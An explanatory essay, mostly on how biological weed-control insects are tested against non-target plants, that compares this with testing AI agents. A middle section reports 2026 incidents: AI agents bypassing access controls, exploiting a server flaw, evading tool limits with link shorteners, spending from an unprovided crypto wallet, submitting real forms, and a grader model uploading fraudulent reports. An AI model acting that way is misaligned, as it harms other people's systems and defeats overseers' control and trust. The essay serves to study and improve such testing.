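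Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, and separately Alexander Turner and colleagues, tried comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. Turner's penalty for an action *a* was based on

|*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, nothing)|

added up over a set of other goals, where *Q* is how well the robot could still achieve a goal after that step. An action that closes off many options, such as smashing something, costs a lot. The robot no longer gains by putting the vase back. But it also has less reason to clean up after itself. If it opens a door and wind may later blow over a vase, it pays once for opening the door and gains nothing by closing it.

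These methods worked in small simulated worlds, and in 2020 Turner and two colleagues extended one to SafeLife, a more complicated game. Developers then built AI agents on large language models and mostly tried to limit side effects through instructions, permissions and training in acceptable behaviour. Side-effect penalties are hard to apply to the open web, where no one can write down the state of the world or measure how much it has changed.

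The vase on the belt is a problem because the robot is trying to lower its own penalty. A tester who only wants to measure harm can compare the result with what would have happened if the AI agent had never acted. In a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment, the tester can run the same scenario with and without the agent and look for differences. Neuenschwander's colleagues made a similar comparison by keeping the cassava wasp off some plots. The problem returns if a developer later trains the model to score well on the measurement. On the live internet, the tester can't make this comparison because there is no second copy of the internet to run without the agent.

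For release decisions, Devos and colleagues suggest asking instead whether the new activity causes harms that current practice does not. People already clear tamarisk with herbicide and machinery, which can also destroy nests. It is often natural to compare an AI agent with a person doing the same job. A researcher collecting public statistics also puts a little load on a government server, but would usually stop if the site refused access.

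### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts its cases into four groups. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own web-reading tool.

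Actions in the first three groups affected other people's systems. The link-shortening cases mainly involved breaking a limit in Anthropic's own tool, so they fit the definition poorly unless the shortcut harmed someone else. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and rates them as much less severe than the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

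OpenAI published six reports of its own in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, and a month later the list had grown to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One model bypassed the controls that had blocked it and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website, although its written reasoning had raised the question of whether this was ethical. Another paid for something it needed with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

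The list covers misalignment, which is a broader category than off-target effects because it includes any action the developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. In the most recent case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. On that description, the model was corrupting its assigned work, which is closer to sabotage than to an off-target effect.

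The Australian case caused the most political trouble. On 18 June a research model entered a restricted portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reported that the model reached "public and non-public files". OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The company apologised for the access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

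Most of these cases did little measurable damage. It would still be better to count them, as Hinz and colleagues counted insect attacks, and to record the harm separately, because the outcome often depended on luck or on someone else's defences. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that outcomes are a poor criterion because nobody knows them when prevention has to work. They also warn against treating a developer's view of what is acceptable as the view of the people affected.

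#### Which kind of attack do they resemble?

The hospital-bed case looks most like spillover. The model was doing a research task and harmed a data source much like the ones it could legitimately use. Nothing suggests that it would have kept visiting the site after the task ended. The Medicare case looks similar, as do Anthropic's cases of data behind a token or a fee.

The trigger is different, though. Insects spill over when they are crowded, while these AI agents went too far when something blocked them. Anthropic calls most of its cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The trigger in these cases is closer to that of collateral damage, which begins when insects run out of weed. For example, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that AI agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications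 to a live government site after their practice environments failed to load. A test in which the practice site always loads would miss this behaviour.

None of the published cases is clearly a sustained attack, in which an AI agent keeps acting against a non-target even without the task that first led it there. Lasting damage is not enough, since the categories concern whether the attack continues. The AI agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer comes closer. It kept going after he rejected its code, but it was still pursuing the same goal. The lack of examples is weak evidence that sustained attacks do not happen, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports come largely from their own tests and internal use, where tasks end, and OpenAI took months to notice some of its cases.

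The false police tip fits none of the three kinds. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. The random selection sent the model to the police site, so it did not stray from a permitted site to a forbidden one. Testers could have checked for off-target effects only after someone at Anthropic had decided which pages, and which actions on them, were outside the target.

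## Choosing what to test against

No one can test a biocontrol agent on every plant it might meet after release. Australia alone has more than 1,000 native species of *Acacia*. Researchers therefore draw up a test list, the set of non-targets they will expose to the agent before release. Choosing well matters because nearly all the attacks that tests failed to predict were on plants that nobody had tested.

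### From crops to native plants

Hinz and colleagues divide the history of test lists in weed control into three eras. Until about 1960, researchers either tested nothing or checked only that the insect would not attack crops. They chose plants that were valuable at the time, whether or not those plants had anything in common with the weed. Such a test could show that wheat was safe but gave little idea of what else the insect might eat.

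Between 1961 and 1990, researchers tested more relatives of the weed, usually from its home region, to find the insect's actual host range. Tests of the thistle weevil followed this pattern. From about 1990, researchers increasingly added plants native to the country where the insect would be released.

Hinz and colleagues link this last change to new social and economic values, though the native relatives had been at risk all along. The change also coincided with new laws. Australia passed its Biological Control Act in 1984 and South Africa its Environment Conservation Act in 1989. The United States had enacted its National Environmental Policy Act in 1970, but the policies under it took effect only in the 1990s.

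### Working outwards from the weed

In 1974 the biological control researcher A. J. Wapshere published the centrifugal phylogenetic method, which most weed programmes still use. "Centrifugal" means moving away from a centre, and a phylogeny is a family tree of species. An insect that lives on only a few plants recognises them by features such as their chemistry and shape. Related plants tend to share these features, so a plant should be in less danger the more distantly it is related to the weed.

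The researcher starts with other forms of the weed's own species and then tests other species in its genus, other genera in its family, and other families in its order, choosing a few plants from each group. The list expands "until specificity is established", according to iBiocontrol's glossary entry *centrifugal phylogenetic approach*. Suppose an insect breeds on the weed and two other species in its genus, but on nothing else in the family. The researcher can infer that the insect's host range ends inside the genus and that plants in other families are probably safe. If the insect unexpectedly survives on a more distantly related plant, the researcher adds that plant's relatives to the list.

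This inference is the method's main advantage over a list of crops. Testing 20 plants in order of kinship also gives evidence about untested plants, whereas a list of 20 crops gives only 20 separate results.

Programmes rarely choose test plants by kinship alone. Researchers in the United States sort them into seven categories, listed in *Complete host specificity test plant list and associated data* (Blossey, Häfliger and colleagues, 2018). Four are based on kinship: genetic types of the weed, species in its genus or a closely related one, other members of its family, and similar plants from other families in its order. Another covers threatened species in the weed's family. Of the remaining two, one covers plants from other orders that resemble the weed in form, physiology or chemistry, and the other covers any plant on which the insect or its close relatives have been found.

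Blossey and colleagues used these categories to test two European moths proposed against the introduced form of common reed. North America also has a native subspecies of the reed, so the most important non-target was in the innermost category. Caterpillars of both moths fed or survived on all five native populations tested. In the outer categories, the results followed kinship only roughly. Caterpillars of one moth or the other at least began to feed on wheat, rice and two bulrushes from another family, but not on maize or barley, which are grasses like the reed. Starting to feed does not make a plant a host, so the researchers went on to test these plants in more detail.

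The wider record supports Wapshere's premise. Of the 132 cases of non-target attack that Hinz and colleagues analysed, 76% were on plants in the weed's family, and 45% were on plants in its genus. Of the 32 cases outside the family, 19 were collateral damage. The other 13 came from five insects with broad diets, released against lantana between 1902 and 1960 with little or no testing. The share of cases within the family rose from 50% for releases before 1960 to 85% for releases between 1991 and 2008. Some of this pattern may come from the method, since biologists who expect attacks on relatives probably check those plants first.

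The same reasoning helps in choosing which weeds to attack. An insect released against a weed with no native relatives has fewer other plants to harm, which is why cactus insects were a safe choice for Australia. Prickly acacia is a much harder target there because it has many native relatives.

### A worked list: prickly acacia

Prickly acacia, a tree from southern Asia, was once promoted in Queensland for shade and fodder and now infests more than 7 million hectares of grassland there. Taylor and Dhileepan's *Implications of the changing phylogenetic relationships of Acacia s.l.* traces how the test lists for its biological control have changed since the programme began in 1980.

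Researchers tested the first insect, a seed-feeding beetle, on 54 non-target plants. Twenty-four came from the pea subfamily, which includes many crops, and only eight were Australian acacias. At the time, botanists placed prickly acacia in the genus *Acacia*, so Australia's native acacias looked like its close relatives. Later test lists included more native acacias, about 35 by the early 2000s.

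DNA studies then split the genus. Prickly acacia now belongs to *Vachellia*, and its nearest relatives outside that genus include small shrubs called *Neptunia*. The Australian acacias are more distant, so Taylor and Dhileepan drew up a new list of 46 non-targets, arranged by degrees of separation from the weed on the family tree. The degrees are approximate because botanists are still working out many of the relationships.

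| Degrees of separation | Group | Species on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *Vachellia*, the weed's own genus | 5 |
| 1 | Nearest other genera, including *Neptunia* | 4 |
| 2 | *Adenanthera* and *Entada* | 2 |
| 3 | *Senegalia* | 1 |
| 4 | *Albizia* and *Parachidendron* | 2 |
| 5 | *Acacia* | 26 |
| 6–7 | Other plants in the same subfamily | 2 |
| 8–10 | Other legume subfamilies | 4 |

More than half the species on the list are five degrees of phylogenetic separation from prickly acacia. Taylor and Dhileepan kept so many acacias because Australians value them highly and regulators demand assurance that they are safe. Ten of the 26 acacias were chosen because they have finely divided leaves like the weed's, which only about 7% of Australian acacias have.

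The choice of test plants also depends on which ones researchers can get. Australia has nine native species of *Vachellia*, but the list includes only four of them, plus one introduced species, because the native ones grow in remote places and nobody cultivates them. *Field Assessment of the Host Range of Aculus mosoniensis* describes tests in Italy of a mite for use against tree of heaven. Europe has no other plants in the tree's family, so the researchers began with its order, and their final choice of 14 non-targets depended on what Italian nurseries could supply.

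The old family tree could have led to a mistake, because the first list contained no *Neptunia*. The omission probably did no harm, since the beetle was too large to develop in such small seeds. But researchers later found that *Neptunia* was a suitable host for two other insects they were considering, a scale insect and a moth. Tests based on a list like the first one would have missed this.

Taylor and Dhileepan think even their new list is longer than it needs to be. They favour a revision of Wapshere's method that David Briese proposed in 2003 and 2005. Briese wanted researchers to measure relationships on the family tree instead of sampling as many named groups as possible. They would also consider where plants grow, and would drop the unrelated "safeguard" species that Wapshere had included as an extra check. The goal would be to find the edge of the host range rather than to declare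 plants safe one at a time. Regulators still expect the broader sample, though Taylor and Dhileepan say it mainly provides comfort.

The case of the lantana bug *Aconophora* partly supports both sides. Including a few distant species on its test list might have revealed its broad diet, and choosing lantana's relatives more thoroughly could have revealed the risk to fiddlewood, which it attacked worst.

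Outside reviewers sometimes fill such gaps. Researchers studying a moth proposed as a control for ox-eye daisy added plants to their test list after comments from US and Canadian reviewers, and more after an Australian specialist's review, bringing the list to 74 non-targets, according to *Host Range and Impact of Dichrorampha aeratana*. Applicants in Australia can also publish a proposed list for comment before testing, although the Department of Agriculture's *Host test lists* showed none open in February 2026.

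A list of test species can be much shorter if other countries have already tested the same insect. Weyl, Rehman and Ali (2021), in *The Host Range and Risk Assessment of the Stem-Boring Weevil, Listronotus setosipennis*, examined a weevil for use in Pakistan against parthenium, a weed in the daisy family. Pakistan has 758 species in that family, but they tested only 22 species and cultivars, ten of them sunflowers. They relied on earlier work in other countries, which included 68 non-target species in Australia alone, according to the paper's later *Correction*. Among the non-targets they tested, the weevil laid eggs only on the sunflowers. Relying on earlier tests in this way depends on the insect being the same in each country.

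### Where chemistry predicts better than kinship

Kinship is a proxy for the features an insect responds to, and sometimes a poor one. The weevil *Ceutorhynchus cardariae* attacks hoary cress, a weed in the mustard family. It also accepts some distant relatives of the weed but rejects some close ones. Rapo, Schaffner and colleagues (2019), in *Feeding intensity of insect herbivores*, tested whether plant chemistry could explain this.

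The researchers looked at glucosinolates, compounds that deter many insects but help specialists recognise their food. They caged single female weevils on the leaves of 13 species in the mustard family, including hoary cress, and counted the feeding punctures after 48 hours. They then measured how much each species differed from hoary cress in its mix of 26 glucosinolates and, separately, in the sequence of one gene.

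The weevils made an average of 125 punctures on hoary cress. They made only 3 on *Lepidium crenatum*, which is in the same genus, but 47 on *Draba nemorosa*, the second most distant plant in the study. When the researchers put kinship, the total amount of glucosinolates and the mix of glucosinolates into one statistical model, the mix predicted feeding (*p* = 0.016) and kinship did not (*p* = 0.76).

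This is an exception to Wapshere's premise, but a limited one. Every plant in the experiment belonged to the mustard family, so kinship had already narrowed the search. The researchers also chose plants that the weevil could use and plants that it could not from among both close and distant relatives, so the study cannot show how often kinship is a poor guide. They call such scattered host ranges rare and describe the link with chemistry as relatively weak.

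The amount the weevil ate of a plant also didn't reliably show whether it could develop there. In earlier tests it had failed to develop on *Draba nemorosa*, although it readily eats the leaves. It had developed on *Stanleya pinnata*, which the females in this experiment barely ate. Neither the plants' chemistry nor how closely they were related predicted feeding by a second insect, the diamondback moth, which has a broader diet.

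Rapo and colleagues suggest choosing test plants by their chemistry when early results show that an insect's hosts are scattered across distantly related plants. For most insects, it still makes sense to start with the target weed's close relatives.

### What test suites for AI agents cover

In several test suites for AI agents published in 2026, scenarios were chosen by type of harm. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides unsafe behaviour into five broad dimensions and 16 subcategories, such as exceeding authority or ignoring harmful side effects. Experts wrote seven scenarios for each subcategory. A language model then generated 100 more for each, and a selection process kept 60 of these while limiting repetition of similar settings and tools. This gave 67 scenarios per subcategory and 1,072 in all.

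In tests where a simulated user pressed them to make mistakes, 12 AI agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. Because of that pressure, the figure is not an estimate of how often they would cause harm in ordinary use.

Other suites rely on similar categories. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) takes its categories from an earlier benchmark. Its instructions are all harmless, and the danger appears while the AI agent works. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests whether AI agents can repair damage, using 50 scenarios across five types of harm, including lost data and financial loss.

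Like the crop lists used before 1960, these suites start with what people want to protect, which is reasonable, but they don't order scenarios by how likely the AI agent is to cause each harm. A good result therefore gives little evidence about anything outside the suites' categories. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) makes the related criticism that two other suites use scenarios and checks their designers fixed in advance for particular harms. OverEager-Bench tests for actions beyond the scope of a harmless request, and ClashBench tests for AI agents that complete one job by disrupting another.

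*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) comes closer to Wapshere's approach because it starts with ordinary computer tasks. It repeatedly alters a harmless instruction and looks for damage an AI agent could do by misunderstanding it. *VeriHarm-Bench* keeps the original check for success on each altered task and adds an automatic check for harm, so it can count the runs in which an AI agent both finishes the task and does damage.

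But *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* searches only until it finds harm, whereas Wapshere's search continues until it no longer finds any. Finding one harmful case proves that the harm is possible, but does not show the range of cases in which it occurs.

A test can also cover only a few settings. *SEAM* (2026) tests AI agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that they can notice only by combining two harmless facts. The paper acknowledges that it uses just two applications, both built for the benchmark, and that it generates its tasks from rules.

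### What could replace kinship

Software systems have no family tree that would predict what an AI agent does to them. To work outwards from the target, testers would need a measure of distance that tracks how likely the agent is to act on a system.

Testers could use shared credentials as one measure of how close something is to the AI agent's intended target. The closest group would be other records in the application where the agent is working. Next would come other applications that the same login opens, then systems whose passwords the agent could find, and finally public systems where it has no account. A tester could draw up most of this list from the harness's permissions.

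The closest evidence comes from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested AI agents on simulated office work. In 12.8% of successful runs, the agent also caused side effects that its task did not authorise. The rate was about twice as high for tasks involving linked data or several tools as for those involving independent or externally reachable data. This suggests that connections between systems matter, but the study did not compare systems by shared credentials.

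Some of the real incidents don't fit this ordering well. A tester who started with the AI agent's own logins and worked outwards would have reached the government website that had the hospital-bed data last, if at all.

A second possible way to order the list is by resemblance. An AI agent might confuse a practice database with a live one that has almost the same name, or treat a real booking site like the test version it has just used. Models choose actions partly based on names and page layouts, so these might guide an agent as plant chemistry guides the weevil. Ordering by credentials and ordering by resemblance are both untested suggestions, drawn from the comparison with plants and not from measurements of what AI agents damage.

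The third candidate orders situations instead of systems. A tester would begin with a task the agent can easily finish within its limits. The next version might remove a file, the one after that might withhold a password, and the last would make the task impossible to finish without breaking a rule. This idea has more support, because Anthropic attributes most of its published cases to persistence in the face of an obstacle, and found that its earlier tests had lacked the situation that caused harm. But we can't tell from incident reports how much an obstacle raises the risk, and whether the risk rises with each step is also untested.

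Obstacles to a task may also help testers identify which systems are in danger. The hospital-bed website held data that the model was trying to get for its task. A tester could list everything a task requires, remove one item at a time, and place a forbidden source of that item within reach. This would be closer to choosing test species by their chemistry than by their kinship, since it starts with what attracts the AI agent. The method is another untested suggestion, prompted by a handful of incidents.

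A test list should probably include nearly empty environments too. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four simulated public-service workplaces, including a hospital planning its wards and a city allocating a budget. A specialist in each field checked the files for realism. They ran ten models in these workplaces with open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want" and compared the results with earlier runs in a nearly empty sandbox.

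The AI agents tested the limits of their environment in an average of 0.87 turns per run in the nearly empty sandbox and 0.34 in the workplaces, about 60% lower. Kozachek and Srivastava conclude that good behaviour in a scenario full of information does not show that an AI agent will behave well in sparse conditions, which can also occur in deployment.

The behaviour they measured was mild. In the workplaces, the models mostly reasoned about blocked software imports and made few attempts to escape. The models, which included GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and the size of the effect depends on how the prompts are worded. So the study shows that an environment's contents can change how an AI agent treats its limits, but not that empty environments lead to serious harm.

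Researchers could test the proposed orderings much as Rapo and colleagues tested kinship. They could place decoy systems at several distances from the target in a sandbox, block the assigned task, and count how often the AI agent interferes with each decoy. If interference falls steadily with distance under one of the orderings, testers could work outwards from the target and stop once interference ceases. Otherwise, good behaviour near the target would be weak evidence of how the agent treats systems further away.

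## How host range is measured in cages and in the field

How researchers expose an insect to each plant on the test list can greatly change the result. In the laboratory, a weevil that lives on the water weed hydrilla fed on 16 plant species. In Australia, where the weevil is native, biologists found wild populations on only seven of these, and it was common on just one, as Van Driesche and Hoddle (1997) recount in *Should arthropod parasitoids and predators be subject to host range testing*.

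An insect's fundamental host range is the set of species it can use when confined with them. *Successes we may not have had* (2014) includes a plant in this range only if the insect can complete its life cycle on it. The realised host range is the set of species the insect does use in the field, and is usually smaller than the fundamental range.

Cage and field results differ partly because an insect chooses a host in stages. It detects a plant's smell or colour from a distance, flies or walks to it, and then tastes it before feeding or laying eggs. In a small cage the insect is already beside the plant, so it skips the first stages, and it can't leave. Schaffner, Smith and Cristofaro (2018), in *A review of open-field host range testing to evaluate non-target use*, add that an insect in the wild may leave a usable plant alone because its preferred host is plentiful nearby or because it rarely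 meets the other plant.

A test gives a false positive when the insect harms a non-target species that it would not harm in the field, and a false negative when it spares a species that it later harms. Schaffner and colleagues would like to drop both terms. They argue that when an insect lays eggs on an unexpected plant, the result is not false, because it shows that the insect stops being selective under certain conditions. The useful question is whether those conditions will occur after release.

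### Tests in cages

In the simplest no-choice test, researchers put young larvae on a single plant species and record whether they feed, grow and become fertile adults. The test is severe because larvae that don't eat the plant starve. In *To release or not to release*, Paynter rates it about 100% reliable for finding the fundamental host range.

Cage tests don't reliably predict which plants an insect will attack in the field. New Zealand released a flea beetle against ragwort in 1983, although its larvae could develop on a native relative, *Senecio wairauensis*, in starvation tests. Researchers have since found no sign of attack on the native plant. Paynter points out that rejecting the beetle because of the cage results would have stopped a very successful programme.

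Larvae often accept plants on which their mothers would never lay eggs, so researchers also cage egg-laying females with each plant. They can rear the offspring for several generations on the non-target plant alone. According to CSIRO, the population sometimes crashes, which shows that the insect could not sustain itself on that plant.

A choice test offers the insect a non-target species alongside its normal host. This is meant to reduce false positives, since an insect is less likely to try other species when its normal host is available. But the test can miss a real danger if the insect will sometimes be without that host.

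In choice tests, female broom seed beetles laid all their eggs on Scotch broom, the target weed. After its release in New Zealand, the beetle also attacked tagasaste, a related shrub that people grow there. Tagasaste flowers before broom, so beetles that come out of hibernation early find tagasaste in flower but not broom. When researchers later ran no-choice tests, the beetle accepted tagasaste.

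Paynter, Fowler and Groenteman (2017), in *Making weed biological control predictable, safer and more effective*, describe a similar surprise with the gorse pod moth. Its second generation emerges when little gorse is in flower and attacks other introduced, summer-flowering plants of the pea family, such as bird's-foot trefoil. Moths from Portugal strongly preferred gorse to trefoil in choice tests, but the number of eggs they laid on the two plants did not differ significantly in no-choice tests.

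The no-choice tests had shown that moths from England were highly specific, but the programme also released moths from Portugal, which later tests showed have a broader host range. A no-choice test may be nearly perfect for the population in the cage and still fail to predict the host range of another population of the same species.

Whether a choice or a no-choice cage test is more realistic depends on the insect's life in the field, especially on whether it will meet the non-target species without the target present. For fungi that spread passively, Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* suggests no-choice tests, which makes sense because a drifting spore does not select the plant it lands on.

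### Tests without a cage

An open-field test puts non-target plants outdoors, usually in the insect's home range, where the insect is free to fly off or search for a better host. Biologists published the first one in 1963. Early tests often screened many plants at once, but most published between 1999 and 2015 tried to resolve conflicting results from cage tests.

The layout of the plants can affect the result, because an insect may never try a few test plants standing among thousands of weeds. Researchers can reverse the proportions. One team did this with a weevil proposed for controlling yellow starthistle in the United States, which had attacked safflower, an oilseed crop, in no-choice tests. The team placed weevils on a row of starthistle with four rows of safflower on each side, so that any insect leaving the weed had to cross the crop. The weevils infested 54% of the starthistle plants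 and none of the 1,021 safflower plants.

Although none of the 1,021 safflower plants was attacked, the risk may not be zero. The team concluded that the chance of attack on a plant under those conditions was below 0.74%. If it were 0.74%, the chance that all the plants would escape attack would be only about 1 in 2,000. However, this calculation treats each plant as an independent trial, even though plants in one field share the same weather and weevils. As of 2018, the weevil had not received a US release permit despite this result.

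A successful biocontrol agent eventually makes its host scarce. To imitate this, researchers use two-phase tests, in which they let the insects settle on a plot containing both the weed and non-target plants, then remove the weed. When Briese and colleagues did this with four insects that feed on blue heliotrope, two species quickly left. A third stayed on a non-target plant for several days, nibbled at it and disappeared. The fourth moved onto a non-target plant and fed there, which a test with the weed always present would have missed.

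Researchers in China used three test designs to study a leaf beetle that feeds on common ragweed and might attack sunflowers. The beetle laid no eggs on sunflower when the two plants grew in alternating rings. It laid 0.1% of its eggs on sunflower when ragweed grew in a central square with sunflower around it at a distance, and 3% in a two-phase test. The risk was low in all three tests, but it rose as ragweed became harder to find.

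Open-field tests can also miss a host when plants flower at different times. In one such test, the broom seed beetle did not attack an important non-target plant, but in a cage where researchers had made the plants flower together, it appeared to attack that plant as much as broom. Schaffner and colleagues therefore want every test to include target plants, to show that the insects were able to attack a plant.

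Many open-field tests fail before they produce a result. The weed is often rare in its native range because its natural enemies suppress it, and it may grow in remote or unstable regions. Schaffner, Smith and Cristofaro have lost experiments to drought, rain, cold winters and plant disease. Some countries refuse permission to grow New Zealand's native plants, and many New Zealand *Clematis* species grow poorly in Britain.

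Surveys of wild hosts avoid these problems because the insect and the plants already live in the same place. Biologists search the plants around the weed in its home range and check published records and museum specimens. Van Driesche and Hoddle warn that these records contain misidentified insects, and that a plant may be missing from them only because nobody examined it. A survey also can't cover a plant that grows only in the country of release. Surveys are most useful for crops grown in many parts of the world, such as eggplant.

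### The nightshade beetles

Test results on eggplant delayed the release of two North American leaf beetles in South Africa for years. The beetles, *Leptinotarsa texana* and *Leptinotarsa defecta*, eat silverleaf nightshade, a weed of cropland and pasture there. In cages they did not attack potato, tomato or tobacco, but they developed on eggplant and on five native South African nightshades. Olckers, Zimmermann and Hoffmann (1995) report in *Interpreting Ambiguous Results of Host-Specificity Tests in Biological Control of Weeds* that, in starvation tests, the beetles were not consistently less fit on these plants than on the weed.

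Choice tests in small cages were inconclusive, but in walk-in cages the females strongly preferred to lay their eggs on the weed. South Africa cleared both beetles for release in 1992, about seven years after testing began.

Olckers and Hulley (1994), in *Resolving ambiguous results of host-specificity tests*, give four reasons for the decision. Neither beetle attacks eggplant in North America. Many South African insects already feed on eggplant but do little damage compared with its main pests. Farmers also rotate the crop and spray it heavily, which should keep the beetles out.

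The remaining ground was a comparison with a local insect, a South African leaf beetle whose natural hosts are wild nightshades. The beetle also fed on eggplant in indoor cages, but it preferred its natural hosts in large outdoor ones. Researchers could observe this beetle in the field, so they could judge how much the indoor cages exaggerated its appetite for eggplant. All four grounds concern eggplant, though, so they do little to settle the risk to the five native nightshades.

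Heap (2018), in *Silverleaf nightshade biological control*, calls the release of *L. texana* a spectacular success, with no field reports of off-target damage. However, an absence of reports is weaker evidence than a survey that found no damage.

Heap's team hoped to repeat the success in Australia and imported 152 of the beetles from South Africa in 2016. In quarantine, *L. texana* developed on 15 native Australian nightshades, one variety of eggplant and four varieties of potato. Potato had passed the South African tests, perhaps because those varieties did not exist at the time. When the team offered a choice of plants in a large cage, the beetle laid eggs on the weed and on three of the native species, and the team ruled out a release.

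Heap took an early field experiment in Texas, where the beetle is native, as proof that it does not use eggplant in the field. Lefoe, Goolsby and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *Predicting the realised host-range of Leptinotarsa texana with open-field experiments*. In five experiments there, they saw no eggs on eggplant, but the beetles also laid few on the silverleaf nightshade beside it, so the results could not rule out eggplant as a host. Larvae that had stripped the nightshade did move onto eggplant and damage it. This spillover would matter to a farmer even if the beetle could never live on eggplant alone.

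### Turning cage results into a score

Australia and South Africa both had to decide how much weight to give a cage test showing that an insect can use a plant. Paynter and his colleagues in New Zealand looked for a way to predict attack in the field from cage results. They reasoned that if an insect does badly on a plant compared with how it does on the target weed, it will probably not live on that plant in the wild.

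Their relative performance score has two parts. Landcare Research's *A prototype tool for calculating relative performance risk scores* gives the calculation:

score = (survival on test plant ÷ survival on weed) × (eggs on test plant ÷ eggs on weed)

Suppose 80% of larvae survive on the weed and 40% on a native plant. The first part of the score, relative survival, is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. If females lay 100 eggs on the weed but only 10 on the native plant, the second part, relative egg-laying, is 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1, and the score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Multiplying makes sense because a female that lays a tenth as many eggs, with half the survival rate, leaves about a twentieth as many adult offspring on the native plant as on the weed.

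To compare the scores with what happened in the field, the researchers collected old test results for 23 biocontrol agents already released in New Zealand. They found 38 pairings of an insect with a non-target plant on which it could develop in a no-choice test. They used surveys and published records to learn which of these plants the insects attacked in the field. No attack occurred in any pairing with a combined score below 0.33.

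Paynter also gives the lowest score at which attack occurred for each test separately:

| Measure | Any attack, including spillover | Sustained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Larval survival, no-choice | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Eggs laid, no-choice | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Eggs laid, choice | 0.06 | No significant link with score |
| Survival × eggs, both no-choice | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Choice tests were the worst at predicting attack in the field, where insects attacked plants that had scored as low as 0.06 in these tests. That low figure was due mainly to two seed-feeders, the broom seed beetle and the gorse pod moth. With seed-feeders excluded, the lowest score for any attacked plant rose to 0.57.

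The combined threshold is almost the same as the threshold for survival alone. Multiplying helps because a plant on which the insect does poorly at both stages then falls well below the threshold, as in the example above.

A threshold also makes it easier to decide how many insects to test. For another weevil, Withers and colleagues calculated that testers would need about 300 replicates to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% survival rate on a native shrub. New Zealand tests normally use about a tenth as many. But if attack becomes likely only when survival reaches 34% of the rate on the weed, testers mainly need to detect survival rates far above 2%. If 80% of the insects survive on the weed, for example, the threshold on the test plant is about 27%.

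New Zealand's regulators have already relied on the score to approve a leaf beetle against the weed tutsan. Native relatives of tutsan were within the beetle's fundamental host range, but the regulators approved it because those plants scored well below the threshold. Researchers could not test the native plants in the field because they could not grow them in Georgia, the beetle's home. Paynter and his co-authors say approval would not have been possible without the score.

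The threshold rests on only 38 pairings, and the researchers derived it from the same cases it fits so closely. Paynter calls some of the old data questionable. Most of the attacked plants were introduced relatives of the weeds, and few cases involved sustained attack. The sample also includes only insects already judged safe enough to release. Landcare Research's *New Insights into Predicting Non-Target Impacts* reports that a later North American study supported the general approach but found that common screening methods could not eliminate the risk without also excluding some safe insects.

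The score was inconclusive for another *Leptinotarsa* beetle, which the Pacific nation of Vanuatu wanted to use against the weed turkey berry. This beetle too could develop on eggplant in cages. Paynter, McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the field host-range of Leptinotarsa undecimlineata*, found that its score indicated a low but not zero risk of sustained attack. Tests over several generations resolved the uncertainty by showing that the beetle could not persist on eggplant. Field records supported this result. Across most of the beetle's home range nobody had reported it on the crop, and in Central America spillover had been minor and infrequent. Paynter and colleagues now want larger datasets before anyone relies on a threshold. Landcare Research's *Prickly solanum 'pico' beetle* dates the release in Vanuatu to November 2024.

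### Can the insect find the plant?

All these methods need living test plants, which is a problem when the plant is endangered. In the United States, researchers need permits to collect such plants, and the plants they obtain may not grow to the stage needed for testing. They often test a more common relative instead.

Park, Schwarzländer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants*, tried to test the rare plants themselves without harming them. They used a seed-feeding weevil, a candidate for controlling houndstongue, and five rare American plants in the same family as houndstongue. They could not get seeds or cuttings to grow for two of the five.

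Researchers placed bags over flowering stems to collect the scent, and cut a few sprigs five centimetres long. In the laboratory, each female weevil walked into a Y-shaped tube and had five minutes to choose an arm. Glass separated the sprigs from the scent, so they could offer the sight and smell of a plant separately or together. They used 20 females in each experiment, except for one plant, for which they used ten.

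The weevils preferred houndstongue whether they could only see the plants or only smell them. With both cues together, just one weevil chose a rare plant over houndstongue. When the choice was between a rare plant and an empty arm with clean air, the weevils avoided the rare plant. The clean-air test matters more for safety because it covers the case in which no houndstongue is nearby.

Park and colleagues conclude that attack on these plants would be extremely unlikely. But the samples are small. If 14% of weevils would choose a rare plant, there would still be about a 5% chance that none in a sample of 20 would do so. The method also tests only the steps that a cage bypasses, so it can't show what a weevil would do if crowding or a gust of wind put it on the plant anyway. It complements a feeding test well, but the team had no feeding test for the two plants it could not grow.

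### Why parasitoids and predators are harder to test

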